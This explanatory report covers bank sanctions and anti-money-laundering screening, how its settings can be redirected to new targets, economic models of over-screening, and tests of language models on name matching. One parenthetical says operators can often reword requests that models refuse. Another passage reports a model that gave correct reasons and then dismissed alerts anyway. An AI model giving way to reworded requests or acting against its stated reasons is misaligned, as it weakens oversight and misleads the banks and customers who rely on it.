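# When fraud and sanctions screening is turned to other ends: the evidence from account closures, and ways to hold a model to its purpose

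## How banks screen customers, and which settings can be redirected

Compliance screening means checking customers and payments for fraud, money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions, as the law or a bank's own rules require. Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts and businesses until they look like honest income. Sanctions are government bans on dealing with certain people, organisations, goods or countries, and a sanctions list is the official list of the people and organisations banned. Banks do most of this work, but payment companies, insurers and public agencies screen people too. A screening system's operator is the body that runs it and can change its settings.

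In *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT* (anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism), Roussos and Hajduk (2025) trace this screening back to the 1970s, when financial institutions began reporting large transactions to the authorities. Institutions began using statistical pattern detection in the late 1990s. From about 2004, they increasingly used machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Roussos and Hajduk note that these systems detect abnormal patterns in what customers do and do not directly identify crimes.

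Nearly every large European bank now uses artificial intelligence. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks use it, including for identity checks, risk profiling and fraud detection. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share of UK firms at 75%, a figure that the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses while a newer survey runs. Neither figure shows how many firms use AI for screening, because a bank that uses it only to write up meetings is also counted.

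The best official account of screening itself is *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks. It describes a global bank, a regional bank, a digital bank and a large commercial bank, all unnamed. HKMA wants banks to adopt AI and chose these four as examples to follow, and the banks reported their own results. The results are therefore better evidence of what the software can do than of what a typical bank gets from it.

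### One customer, one payment

Take an invented customer, Nadia Petrova, who imports furniture and applies for a business account through her phone.

The bank has to establish that a new customer is who she claims to be. She sends a picture of her passport and one of her face, and software compares them. Applying remotely is now normal in Hong Kong, where customers opened 74% of new accounts that way in the last quarter of 2025. HKMA's digital bank also checks each new face against about a million stored images, in one to three seconds, to find faces that appear in several people's applications. Its machine-learning models examine the background too, because gangs that open accounts in bulk tend to use the same rooms. In one case, details such as similar furniture or a similar moving vehicle pointed to organised activity across more than 200 accounts. The commercial bank scores business applicants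 on their device, earlier applications and company records, then uses the score to pass them, reject them or send them for review. A person sees only the applications sent for review, so a rejection apparently needs no human decision.

The bank then checks the customer's name against the sanctions list. An exact comparison would miss variant spellings, so banks use fuzzy matching, which gives each pair of names a similarity score. A simple version counts the letters that differ. "Petrova" and "Petrowa" differ in one letter out of seven, which makes them about 86% similar. If the score is above the bank's threshold, the system raises an alert, which is a match or score that it passes on for a decision. If a Petrowa is on the list, a customer named Petrova triggers an alert at a threshold of 85% but not at 90%. Real products add rules for sound, transliteration and dates of birth. The UK's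 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has assessed sanctions controls at more than 150 firms since February 2022. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) found that 70% of the firms reporting to it used automated screening. Of the firms the FCA examined directly, 76% screened names every day, because a customer can be added to the list at any time. Some banks now also use machine learning, as HKMA's regional bank does for names.

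The bank may also run an adverse-media search, which automatically scans news and other texts for unfavourable mentions of a customer. There is little official evidence on this software. EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered, covers nineteen uses of AI but does not list this one separately. The basic method is to look for the customer's name near words like "bribery", and the hard part is distinguishing people who share a name. *Reflections on Introducing Artificial Intelligence Tools in Support of Anti-Fraud*, an article about AI at the EU's anti-fraud office OLAF, predicts that language models will help investigators decide whether mentions in two different texts refer to the same person.

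The bank uses all this to give Petrova a risk rating, which determines how closely it will watch her. The older method is a scorecard with fixed points for her country, her trade and the products she wants. The regional bank uses a model that keeps recalculating a score between 0 and 1 from a customer's profile, transactions and links to other people.

Petrova, now a customer, sends £4,000 to a workshop abroad. The bank checks the payee's name against the sanctions lists, often in real time, and the payment also goes through transaction monitoring, software that scores payments or accounts for signs of crime. Much of this monitoring still uses rules, such as an alert for any large transfer within a month of the account opening, but a growing part uses learned models. HKMA's global bank runs over a billion transactions a month through one, and reports 60% fewer false positives (alerts about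 people who have done nothing the system is meant to find) than under its old rules. The regional bank kept its rules and added two models after them, one to rank the alerts and another to score the customer as a whole.

If the payment raises an alert, an analyst compares it with what Petrova said her business was, then clears it or escalates it. About 44% of firms told the FCA that they resolve name alerts within one working day on average. At one wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped mandatory escalation steps. The commercial bank uses generative AI to summarise the warning signs for its investigators, and the regional bank has tried out an AI agent that writes the investigation report. Raymond Chan, HKMA's head of enforcement, told banks in a speech that AI applications now sometimes make decisions, and that he would never accept the machine as an excuse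 (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026).

If the bank still suspects crime, it must send the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report (called a suspicious transaction report in Hong Kong). The global bank filed over 137,000 of these in 2025. Each one records a suspicion, and the authorities may never act on it.

The bank may then close the account. The commercial bank HKMA describes is a rare example of how software contributes to that decision. Its learned model gave a high-risk rating to 42% of the customers its old rules had rated medium risk. The bank sent 70% of this group for investigation and ended its relationship with 40%, though HKMA's wording leaves unclear whether that means 40% of the whole group or of those investigated. So between 28% and 40% of the re-rated customers lost their accounts over "financial crime concerns", a judgement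 made by the bank and not a court.

Banks also close accounts without any alert. De-risking is ending or refusing business with a whole category of customers, such as money-transfer shops, instead of judging each one's risk. A bank may also close an account because of reputation risk, the risk that serving the customer will damage the bank's public standing. Debanking means closing or refusing an account, though in political debate the word usually implies that the customer's views or lawful business were the cause. HKMA plausibly argues that better models offer an alternative to de-risking because they let a bank separate risky money-transfer shops from harmless ones, but the commercial bank's experience shows that a finer model can also find many more people to remove.

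### What an operator can change without a new model

Six settings along this chain decide whom the system finds and what becomes of them. None of them requires the operator to build anything.

The most obvious setting to redirect is the list of names that customers are screened against. The FCA found firms and their software vendors supplementing the official lists with internal lists of people and companies they suspected of links to sanctioned parties. One wholesale bank discovered that a client's goods were reaching Russia through a logistics company in a third country, and put that company on its internal list. The FCA rightly presents this as good practice, but the matching software treats a name that a clerk typed in yesterday the same as one from the official list. Some firms also excluded whole categories of listed names and could not show the FCA that anyone senior had recently reviewed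 the decision.

A screening system can find only what is in its input data. Some firms in the FCA's review screen the free-text field of a payment, where the payer types a reference, for high-risk goods and places. That field also holds the names of charities, unions, churches and clinics, so a bank that starts feeding it into a model makes those names visible to the model too, even if no one intended it.

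The threshold can also be changed, usually by editing one number. Lowering it flags more cases, and raising it flags fewer. HKMA's *Thematic Review of Transaction Monitoring Systems and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treated threshold setting as a separate subject for inspection, alongside data quality and detection scenarios.

A supervised model learns from past cases that people have labelled suspicious or not, and then looks for new cases that resemble the suspicious ones. HKMA (2024) lists the usual material as earlier alerts, the results of reviews, and whether the bank filed a suspicious transaction report. The model therefore learns what the bank's staff found suspicious. If staff spend two years closing the accounts of a lawful but unpopular trade and marking the files "financial crime", the model will start to look for similar customers when it is next retrained, without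 any change to its code. A change to the labels is probably slower to take effect, and harder to notice afterwards, than a change to any of the other five settings.

The written instructions given to a language model work the other way, fast and in plain words. OLAF's writers describe how investigators can direct a model to summarise reports with a focus on particular details, such as the method of the fraud or its location. Whoever can edit that text can swap "links to fraud" for "links to a protest movement", and the model will search the same documents for the new thing. (Many models would refuse some such requests, but an operator can often reword them.)

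The last setting determines what happens to the person flagged. At the commercial bank, an alert can lead to a fresh review of the customer, an internal report or controls on her payments. If an operator connects the same alert to an automatic freeze, the consequences for Petrova change greatly, even though the system's accuracy stays the same.

It is often unclear who controls these settings. Several firms had to ask their vendors why certain names produced no alert, and the FCA criticised others for relying on old vendor settings that they had never reassessed. The HKMA's review of sanctions screening, outlined in *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026), covered banks' reliance on commercial databases and on head offices. A change to a screening list can therefore reach a branch from a supplier or from a head office in another country.

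### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers and 100 of them are real targets. Its software catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else, which is generous by the standard of the FCA's tests. It finds 99 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 others, and that is 9,999 people. The share of alerts that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

or about one in a hundred. The software is not bad. Targets are rare, and a small error rate on a huge group yields more people than a high success rate on a tiny one. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

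Better software would still leave most alerts false. If the bank cut its false positives by 60%, as HKMA's global bank reports doing, about 4,000 would remain and roughly one alert in 41 would be right. Raising the threshold can reduce false positives further. If the bank caught only 90 targets and flagged only 0.1% of other customers, about one alert in twelve would be right, but it would miss ten targets instead of one. Banks tend to set thresholds low because regulators punish them, and sometimes their compliance officers personally, for missing launderers, as the New York City Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024) explains.

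The FCA's figures suggest that real base rates can be lower still. Of the firms in its returns that screen repeatedly, 95% had found no true sanctions match among their clients since 2022. Some may have missed one, but as far as these firms know, every alert about a client in that time was false.

### Over-application and repurposing

Over-application is using a system for its stated purpose on far more people than the risk justifies. To catch more launderers, the bank in the example might lower its threshold until the software flags 5% of innocent customers, and restrict every flagged account until the owner sends in papers. It might then catch the hundredth launderer, but it would also restrict 49,995 innocent customers.

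Repurposing means using a system or its data to find people for a reason other than the stated one. HKMA's digital bank keeps a watchlist of faces to find criminals who control other people's accounts. Redirecting a list like that would take only a small change. If an operator loaded photographs from a demonstration into it, the software would pick out the demonstrators among the customers just as fast and about as accurately. Nothing suggests that this bank has done so.

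Export officials call goods dual-use when they have both civil and military applications, and people now apply the term to screening software. It fits because the software contains no definition of crime and flags whatever matches the list, labels or written instructions it has been given. Scholars call the gradual spread of a system or its data to new uses function creep, and it often happens by steps that each look reasonable. The legal principle of purpose limitation restricts this, since an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not freely use them for another.

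In practice the two wrongs can be hard to tell apart. A charity that loses its account after a false alert and a charity that loses it because somebody disliked its cause may receive the same letter. So it makes sense to put the same four questions to every case:

1. Which setting changed?
2. Who changed it?
3. Is software shown to have been involved, or could staff have done this by policy alone?
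4. Which record shows it?

The wholesale bank with the logistics company passes this test easily. The bank changed the list, its monitoring system had raised the alert that started the inquiry, and the FCA's review documents the case. Few contested closures have such clear answers, in large part because of the law on suspicious activity reports.

Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported her, or disclose any information that would reveal that a report exists. It must withhold the report even from a court hearing the customer's lawsuit. In the UK, an employee who tips off a customer can go to prison for up to two years. These rules are sensible, since a launderer who learns of the report will move the money. But they also keep innocent customers from learning why their accounts were closed. An innocent customer gets a closure letter with little or no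 explanation, and cannot find out whether the cause was a report, a false match or a manager's dislike. The bank cannot easily clear itself either, because it may not publish a good reason that rested on a report.

The secrecy does not formally cover everything. In the US, a court can still see the underlying transactions, and a log of changes to a threshold is not a suspicious activity report. Banks still treat such logs as confidential, and disclosing a watchlist entry that stems from a report would reveal that the report exists. Public evidence therefore comes mostly from regulators who can read the files, from lawsuits and official inquiries, and occasionally from leaks. This skews the evidence towards places where somebody had the power to investigate. If a country has no documented repurposing, it may be because nobody was in a position to find it rather than because there was none.

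## Economic models of why banks screen too widely

A bank can close the accounts of many innocent customers because it compares what a customer earns it with what a missed criminal would cost it. This can happen even if the bank dislikes none of them and its software works correctly. Economists have used a similar calculation to explain why banks file so many suspicious activity reports.

### The closure rule

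Suppose a customer is worth V to the bank if she is honest and costs it L if she is a criminal whom it failed to spot. Let p be the chance that she is a criminal. On average, keeping her is worth

(1 − p)V − pL

and closing her account is worth nothing. The bank therefore gains by closing the account when pL is greater than (1 − p)V, which is the same as

p > V / (V + L).

With V at $200 and L at $50,000, the cut-off is 200/50,200, or about 0.4%. Take 1,000 customers whose risk is exactly at that point. About 4 are criminals and 996 are innocent, and the bank still has nothing to gain by keeping them, since the 996 bring in $199,200 and the 4 cost $200,000. (Customers well above the cut-off are guilty more often, so the innocent share of all closures would be lower than this.)

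L is an average, and most of it comes from regulators. *Evaluating the Impact of AML/CFT Regulations* (2016) traces de-risking to the size of the fine and the chance that the authorities will impose one. A $5 million fine with a one in a hundred chance of being imposed gives an L of $50,000. Whyte (2024), in *Debanked*, argues that customers punish banks very little for laundering scandals. HSBC's shares rose about 30% in 2012, the year its money laundering for Mexican drug cartels became public, and its main loss was a $1.9 billion fine from the US government. One bank's share price in one year is weak evidence of how customers react, but the importance of fines is hard to dispute.

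V matters as much as L. A bank that follows the rule keeps a customer worth $2,000 until her risk reaches about 3.8%, nearly ten times the risk it tolerates from the customer worth $200, so it closes small accounts first.

The bank could investigate before closing an account. Whyte, writing for a free-market think tank that wants laundering rules cut back, uses invented figures to explain why it often doesn't. In his example, a customer's account brings in £120 a year and costs £20 to run. Insuring against the risk of an average customer would cost £150, so the bank would lose £50 on her. If the bank knew she was low-risk, the insurance would cost £50 and the bank would make £50. But finding out costs £100, so the bank closes the account.

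The same step can be added to the closure rule. If an enquiry costs K and settles the matter, the bank's expected gain from making one is (1 − p)V − K. For the 1,000 customers at the cut-off, an enquiry is better than closing the account whenever K is below about $199. If each enquiry costs $300, the bank closes all 1,000 accounts without checking them, but at $50 it checks them all and closes four. This is the best economic argument for better screening software, and a strong one, although real enquiries often leave some doubt.

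The rule also leaves out the customer's loss from closure. If losing her account costs an innocent customer $2,000, and the bank had to count that loss as its own, the cut-off would rise to 2,200/52,200, or about 4.2%. When the probability that a customer is a launderer is between 0.4% and 4.2%, the bank gains by closing the account but society, on these figures, does not. That gap is one measure of over-application. It depends on L matching the harm that a launderer does, and nobody knows whether it does. If the true harm is much greater, some of those closures are justified.

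Banks do not know L precisely either, and may play safe. *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*, by de Koker and Casanovas, draws on a South African study of why banks designed controls stricter than the law required, a practice compliance staff call gold plating. The study dates from a time when the law gave banks fixed rules, but de Koker and Casanovas conclude that the same pressures persist now that banks must judge risk for themselves.

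### Crying wolf

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, by the economist Előd Takáts (2006), models a related decision, whether to report a customer. The model has one bank, one government and one payment that may be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the payment, which gives it a high or low signal that is right more often than not. It can also file a report, at a further cost. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but there is no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

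Consider a payment with a low signal, one that looks harmless. Call the remaining chance that it is laundering b, the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering i, the fine F and the cost of a report c. Staying silent costs the bank b × i × F on average, so it reports the payment anyway once

F > c / (b × i).

If a report costs $100, b is 0.1% and i is 5%, the limit is a fine of $2 million. If the fine is higher, the bank reports a payment that it believes is 99.9% likely to be innocent.

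When fines are very low, the bank does not monitor. In a middle range, it monitors and reports only high signals, which is what the government wants. Above that range, it reports everything, so its reports carry no information. Prosecutions therefore rise with fines at first, then fall back to the level they would have had without monitoring. At that point, society is worse off than with no fines, because it also pays for the monitoring and paperwork.

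Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, and a fee for each report to discourage careless ones. He also argues that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because a government that is more worried about laundering will investigate more. That raises i, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank.

The middle range of fines can also disappear. If reporting costs too little compared with monitoring, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor is large enough to make it report everything. Takáts warned that technology would probably cut the cost of reporting, and the AI agent that HKMA's regional bank tried out for writing investigation reports could do this. In this model, such software could make the reports less useful overall.

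The American record up to 2004 fits the theory. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, levied $0.1 million in fines over missing reports in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Many other things changed in those years, especially after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts himself calls the evidence scattered.

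Italian data are better but give mixed evidence. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks that inspectors visited in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks that they did not visit. Inspected banks then filed about 18% more reports, mainly where the authorities had followed up with disciplinary action. The reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit rated important rose about as much as those it rated unimportant, which does not fit the "crying wolf" model. However, inspected banks also marked a larger share of their reports as high-risk, while the unit's ratings showed no such shift. The banks may simply have wanted to look more diligent.

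dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, examined Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, after the law had begun to ask banks for their own judgement of risk. They concluded that banks were probably demanding less evidence before they reported, with more false positives and fewer missed launderers as the result. Their measure of how much evidence banks demanded is itself built from counts of reports, so part of the pattern may come from the method. Gara and colleagues have the stronger design. Their finding does not refute Takáts, though, because his model predicts damage only above the limit, and Italian fines may have been below it. Both studies measured reports and neither looked at closed accounts or at the software behind the alerts.

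### When closures train the next model

The closure rule needs a value for p, and banks increasingly take it from a learned model. The Dutch Banking Association's white paper *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* lists the labels that such models learn from in practice, including whether the bank ended its relationship with the customer. The paper accepts that there is "no gold standard for labels" and that a closure is not necessarily a more accurate label than an internal warning.

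A model trained on closures estimates how likely the bank is to close an account. This can differ from p, the chance that the customer is a criminal, and the gap can grow when the model is retrained. Suppose 0.3% of money-transfer shops launder money. That is below the 0.4% cut-off, so the bank should keep them as customers. But last year nervous staff closed the accounts of 2% of them. A model trained on those closures estimates 2%, and the bank treats that figure as p. Since it is five times the cut-off, the bank closes every shop's account. When the model is next retrained, it learns that such shops nearly always lose their accounts.

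The loop would run that fast only at a careless bank. Analysts clear many alerts, and each cleared case returns to the training data as an example of innocent behaviour, which lowers the score. The loop is strongest where the bank closes accounts without investigating, as it does with small accounts that are not worth the cost of an enquiry.

The bank also doesn't find out when it has wrongly closed an account. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated people choosing one after another between two options, each person picking whichever had the better record so far. If the better option happened to start badly, people stopped trying it and its record never recovered. A bank may learn from a police investigation that it kept a criminal as a customer, but an innocent customer who has lost her account makes no more payments there that could clear her.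 The Dutch Banking Association recommends checking a sample of customers below the threshold, which finds missed criminals. To find wrongly closed customers, a bank would have to keep some accounts that it wanted to close and accept the risk of a fine, which few would volunteer to do. The association warns of this feedback loop but reports no actual case of it.

### Can the customer go to a rival?

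An obvious reply is that a customer whom one bank refuses can try another. If five banks each wrongly refuse 5% of innocent applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use one supplier's score with the same threshold, they refuse the same people, and the chance is 5%. Among 10 million innocent applicants, that is the difference between three people with no bank and half a million.

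Real markets fall between these two extremes, but closer to the bad one than one might guess. Suppose a fifth of each bank's mistakes come from a commercial database that all five buy, and the rest are independent. The shared mistakes alone would still exclude 1% of innocent applicants from every bank. Adding more banks would help these people only if one of them did not use the database.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) uses the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar models or data. This often happens because few organisations can afford to build their own models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate for each firm that adopts it. Similarly, each bank could be right to buy the best score on the market, and customers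 as a whole could still be worse off. But the proof covers firms picking the best candidates from a pool, which is not quite what a bank does when it screens customers.

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the harm of employers sharing an algorithm. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the employers use, and a shared algorithm changes only which ten. They allow an exception where each firm accepts everybody above a fixed score, because then separate algorithms do let more people in. They don't think it applies to hiring, since employers do not create jobs just because more candidates score well. But it is the normal case for bank accounts, because a bank has no fixed number of accounts to fill and refuses anyone who crosses its risk threshold.

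They also doubt that separate algorithms make independent mistakes, because developers train them on overlapping data. That weakens the case against a single supplier, but also the reply about rivals, since the 3 in 10 million figure assumes independence. Competition can still offer a bank with a more lenient threshold, but the closure rule limits even that, because every bank in the market faces the fines in L.

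A single supplier does have one advantage. Hedden and Raghavan point out that unfair outcomes are easier to trace to one algorithm than to many, and a supplier that corrects an error corrects it for every bank at once. But the supplier could also change the model's target for every bank just as quickly.

### How a system acquires new targets

The cost model takes the target of screening as given. It can explain why a bank closes 1,000 accounts to remove four launderers. With some stretching, it can also explain why the bank starts closing the accounts of a new group, since anyone with the power to raise L for a lawful trade can give banks a reason to drop its accounts. It does little to explain why people start using a system for something new without noticing that they have made a decision.

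Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. He defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. For example, a bank's staff might start with a list of suspected sanctions evaders, then add the evaders' business partners, then companies that trade in the same goods, then campaigners who oppose the sanctions. Each addition looks like more of the same, but by the end the list serves a different purpose, which people would have wanted to debate if anyone had proposed it openly.

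Koops connects the idea to several older theories. Incrementalism describes policy that changes in steps, each too small to prompt a full review. A ratchet effect makes a step easier to take than to reverse. In a policy spillover, a measure adopted in one field leads officials to adopt it in a neighbouring one. In reverse adaptation, people begin to choose goals that suit the tools they already have. This seems a real temptation for an operator whose software can search every customer record for a new name at almost no extra cost.

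The two kinds of theory predict different outcomes once the threat of fines goes away. If costs drive the screening, a bank should soon stop targeting a group. If a ratchet is at work, the names stay on the list because nobody has the job of removing them. Takáts's remedies would help in the first case but do little in the second. Function creep is the weaker theory in one respect, since it gives no rate or cut-off, and almost any expansion can look like an example of it after the fact.

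For *Criminal Data Function Creep*, Lageson (2026) interviewed people in New Jersey and compared the criminal records that courts and other agencies held on 104 residents with the versions that private companies sold. Agencies create these records to process cases, and companies turn them into background reports and risk scores for employers and landlords. Some of the data was wrong or misleading, and some was inaccessible to the people it described. The sample can't show how common such faults are across the country, but it does show how they cause harm. The agencies and the companies both escaped responsibility, and many people gave up trying to correct their records.

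Reusing suspicious activity reports would probably do even more harm than reusing court records. A court record at least describes something that happened in a case, while a bank under threat of large fines may report a payment that it thinks is almost certainly innocent. That does little harm as long as investigators treat the report as a weak hint. But an employer or a border official who found the same name in a database could easily mistake it for a finding of wrongdoing, and the person named could not challenge it because the reports are secret.

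## Tests of screening software under controlled conditions

The closure rule requires an estimate of the chance that a customer is a criminal, and a bank seldom finds out whether its estimate was right. Researchers avoid this problem by running the software on cases whose answers they already know. They usually take entries from a real sanctions list, alter the spelling, mix in innocent names and count the software's mistakes.

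### Language models against fuzzy matching

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), Allen and Hatfield of the US Federal Reserve took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists. They paired each one in turn with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a harmless variant (such as "Ltd" for "Limited") and a near miss that belonged to somebody else, giving 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches. A language model not used in the main test drafted the variants and near misses, and the researchers reviewed them. Language models and fuzzy matching programs then scored every pair from 0 to 100.

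Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. Four smaller models cut false positives by 80%, with the same gain in detection. Raising the threshold made the fuzzy programs miss many more matches but hardly changed the language models' results, because nearly all the models' scores were close to 0 or 100. The threshold therefore gives an operator much less control over a language model, and the list and the written instructions matter more.

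The test was easier than real screening in some ways. Half of its pairs matched, whereas nearly everyone a bank screens is innocent, so its results are a poor guide to how many of a bank's alerts would be right. Allen and Hatfield also left out personal names, and all ten countries in their data mainly use the Latin alphabet, although Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on the US lists.

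The larger language models were also slow, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that the fuzzy programs finished in seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest using a language model only for doubtful pairs, with a fuzzy score between 45 and 98. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. Speed matters most in payments, so screening there will probably still rely on fuzzy scores in many cases.

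### One pair of names and a moving threshold

The score that compared "Petrova" with "Petrowa" uses edit distance, which counts inserted and deleted characters as well as replaced ones. A common formula is

score = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer name).

Counting edits can make a different company look like a closer match than the same company abbreviated. Allen and Hatfield give "Mellat Insurance Company" as a typical entry, "Mellat Ins. Co." as the same firm abbreviated, and "Mellot Insurance Corp." as a different firm. Abbreviating the 24-character entry takes 11 single-character edits, while changing it to the other firm's name takes only 5.

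| Name on the payment | Same firm as on the list? | Score | Score after tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellat Ins. Co. | Yes | 54 | 75 |
| Mellot Insurance Corp. | No | 79 | 71 |

On the raw names, a threshold of 80 flags neither firm. A threshold of 75 flags the innocent firm but not the sanctioned one. To flag the sanctioned firm, the bank has to set the threshold below 54, which also flags the innocent firm and a great many other insurance companies.

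The last column shows the scores after the kind of cleaning Allen and Hatfield used, which removes punctuation and expands "Co." and "Corp." into full words. The sanctioned firm now scores higher than the other firm, and a threshold of 73 would separate them. But the bank's threshold is 80, so it still misses the sanctioned firm. Commercial products combine several methods and do better.

### What a regulator's test names revealed

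The FCA tests the systems that firms use. It began rolling out a tool for this in July 2022, according to UK Finance, the banking trade body. Firms run invented data through their own software and the FCA examines the results. Finextra, a financial technology news site, put the number of test entities at around 100,000.

The FCA reported in 2026 that 90% of alerts identified the right party when names appeared exactly as on the UK list, and 75% did when the spelling was slightly changed. Both figures improved during the programme. Read literally, these percentages describe only alerts, so they leave out any sanctioned name that raised no alert. They also don't measure how many ordinary customers the same settings would flag.

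The failures often had mundane causes. Some systems excluded one-word names by default, although many people in Indonesia and Afghanistan have only one name. Titles and honorifics lowered some scores below the threshold. Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert.

### Whose names go wrong

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026), by a bank employee in Turkey, measures how detection varies with the origin of a name. Huyut created 12,200 fictional customer records, 1,200 of which represented people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, under names that a Turkish bank might record. Fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 found every listed person whose name matched exactly. It found 90.5% of those whose names came from Cyrillic script and 69% of those with Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a program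 that compares names by learned similarity raised the last two figures to 96% and 74%.

Such misses benefit sanctioned people, but fixing them may harm innocent people. If the bank lowers its threshold to catch Abdurrahman, it will also flag more people who merely have similar names. Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023), in *Through the Fairness Lens*, audited 13 record-matching programs and found unequal errors when names in a group resembled each other more than names elsewhere, and when the data over-represented a group. Both conditions are plausible for a sanctions list.

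Common names cause trouble even without spelling differences. OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and other official records, has its analysts decide which entries describe the same person. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 of these judgements as a test set. In one pair, two men on a Pakistani list are both called Khalid Mehmood but have different fathers and identity numbers. The organisation's older matching program gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1. A Khalid Mehmood who is not on the list but has a similar record would probably score about as high.

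Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave language models two names and asked whether they belonged to the same person. The 601 true pairs joined a person's usual name to an alias, birth name or pseudonym. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, accepted 35.1% of true pairs in Latin script and 8.5% in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, when the question was in Marathi. It correctly rejected over 99% of the false pairs in both scripts. In Devanagari, Gemma-2-2b accepted 91.8% of true pairs but also about three-quarters of the false ones. A bank screening names in Devanagari would therefore miss most listed people if it used Qwen, and would flag many innocent people if it used Gemma.

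Much of Qwen's problem was its threshold. When Gopal and colleagues added a constant to its score for "yes", its accuracy on held-back pairs, averaged across true and false pairs, rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. This suggests that an operator who sets the same threshold for every script can cause more errors in some scripts than in others.

The strongest bias appeared in a test of software for mortgage lenders. *MortarBench* (2026) adds a payment from a named person to a bank statement and asks seven models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". The models flagged 15.7% of payments from people with English names and 74.0% of payments from people with other names. The rate was 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, and writing those names in Latin letters reduced it to 52.9%. The test used only ten names per language, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. A foreign payment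 is not a crime, but a bank that adds risk points for foreign links could give a customer a higher risk rating because of the model's guess.

### Clearing alerts under written instructions

In the main experiment, Huyut gave three open-weight language models, which a bank can run on its own computers, the job of a junior analyst. Each model received the alerts one at a time with the same 291-word policy. The policy allowed a model to dismiss an alert only if the birth dates clearly conflicted or the names were really different, and small date errors and variant spellings did not qualify as either. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that dismissed an alert only when the dates conflicted.

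The rule sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a senior investigator, while the three models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if its miss rate for listed people was at most two percentage points higher than the rule's, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and all three passed. Huyut then traced the rule's misses to a bug that had given 21 of the listed customers wrong birth dates. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody, the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%, and none passed.

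A bank might still prefer the models. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a senior check costs $50 and a missed criminal costs the bank $50,000. Gemma, the model that escalated the fewest innocent customers, would save about 176 checks per 1,000 false alerts, worth $8,800. Each true match among the alerts would add about $775 in expected losses, because Gemma missed roughly one in 65 listed people. Gemma would therefore save the bank money unless there were more than about 11 true matches per 1,000 false alerts, and most firms that report to the FCA have found no true match among their clients for years. The calculation depends on Huyut's mix of invented customers, and a large sanctions fine could reverse the result.

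The models also departed from the policy in different ways. DeepSeek mostly treated small date differences as conflicts, which the policy expressly ruled out. Gemma mostly classified reordered or misspelt names as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen recorded that the name and date were compatible with the listed person, then dismissed the alert anyway. Checking only the bank's policy would not have revealed these errors, because all three models had the same policy. Checking the models' stated reasons would not have been enough for Qwen either, since it often gave correct reasons and still wrongly dismissed the alert.

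Allen and Hatfield tried three styles of prompt and found negligible differences in results, but all three asked for the same thing. Smith and colleagues used software to rewrite their instructions, which barely changed the stronger models' results but greatly changed those of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. On 1,000 pairs of records, 769 of them true matches, its false matches fell from about 86 to 15, while its misses rose from about 10 to 46. The new instructions still asked whether two records described the same person, but they were much shorter and dropped a line making "same person" the default answer.

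In the mortgage test, a different prompting method, in which models had to list every plausible payment, state their assumptions and rate their confidence, narrowed the average gap between English and other names from 58.3 to 33.1 points. With this method, GPT-5.5 stopped labelling any of the personal names foreign, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still labelled at least 90% of those in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script as foreign. The same instruction can therefore fix the problem in one model and barely affect another, so a bank that changes its model has to test its instructions again.

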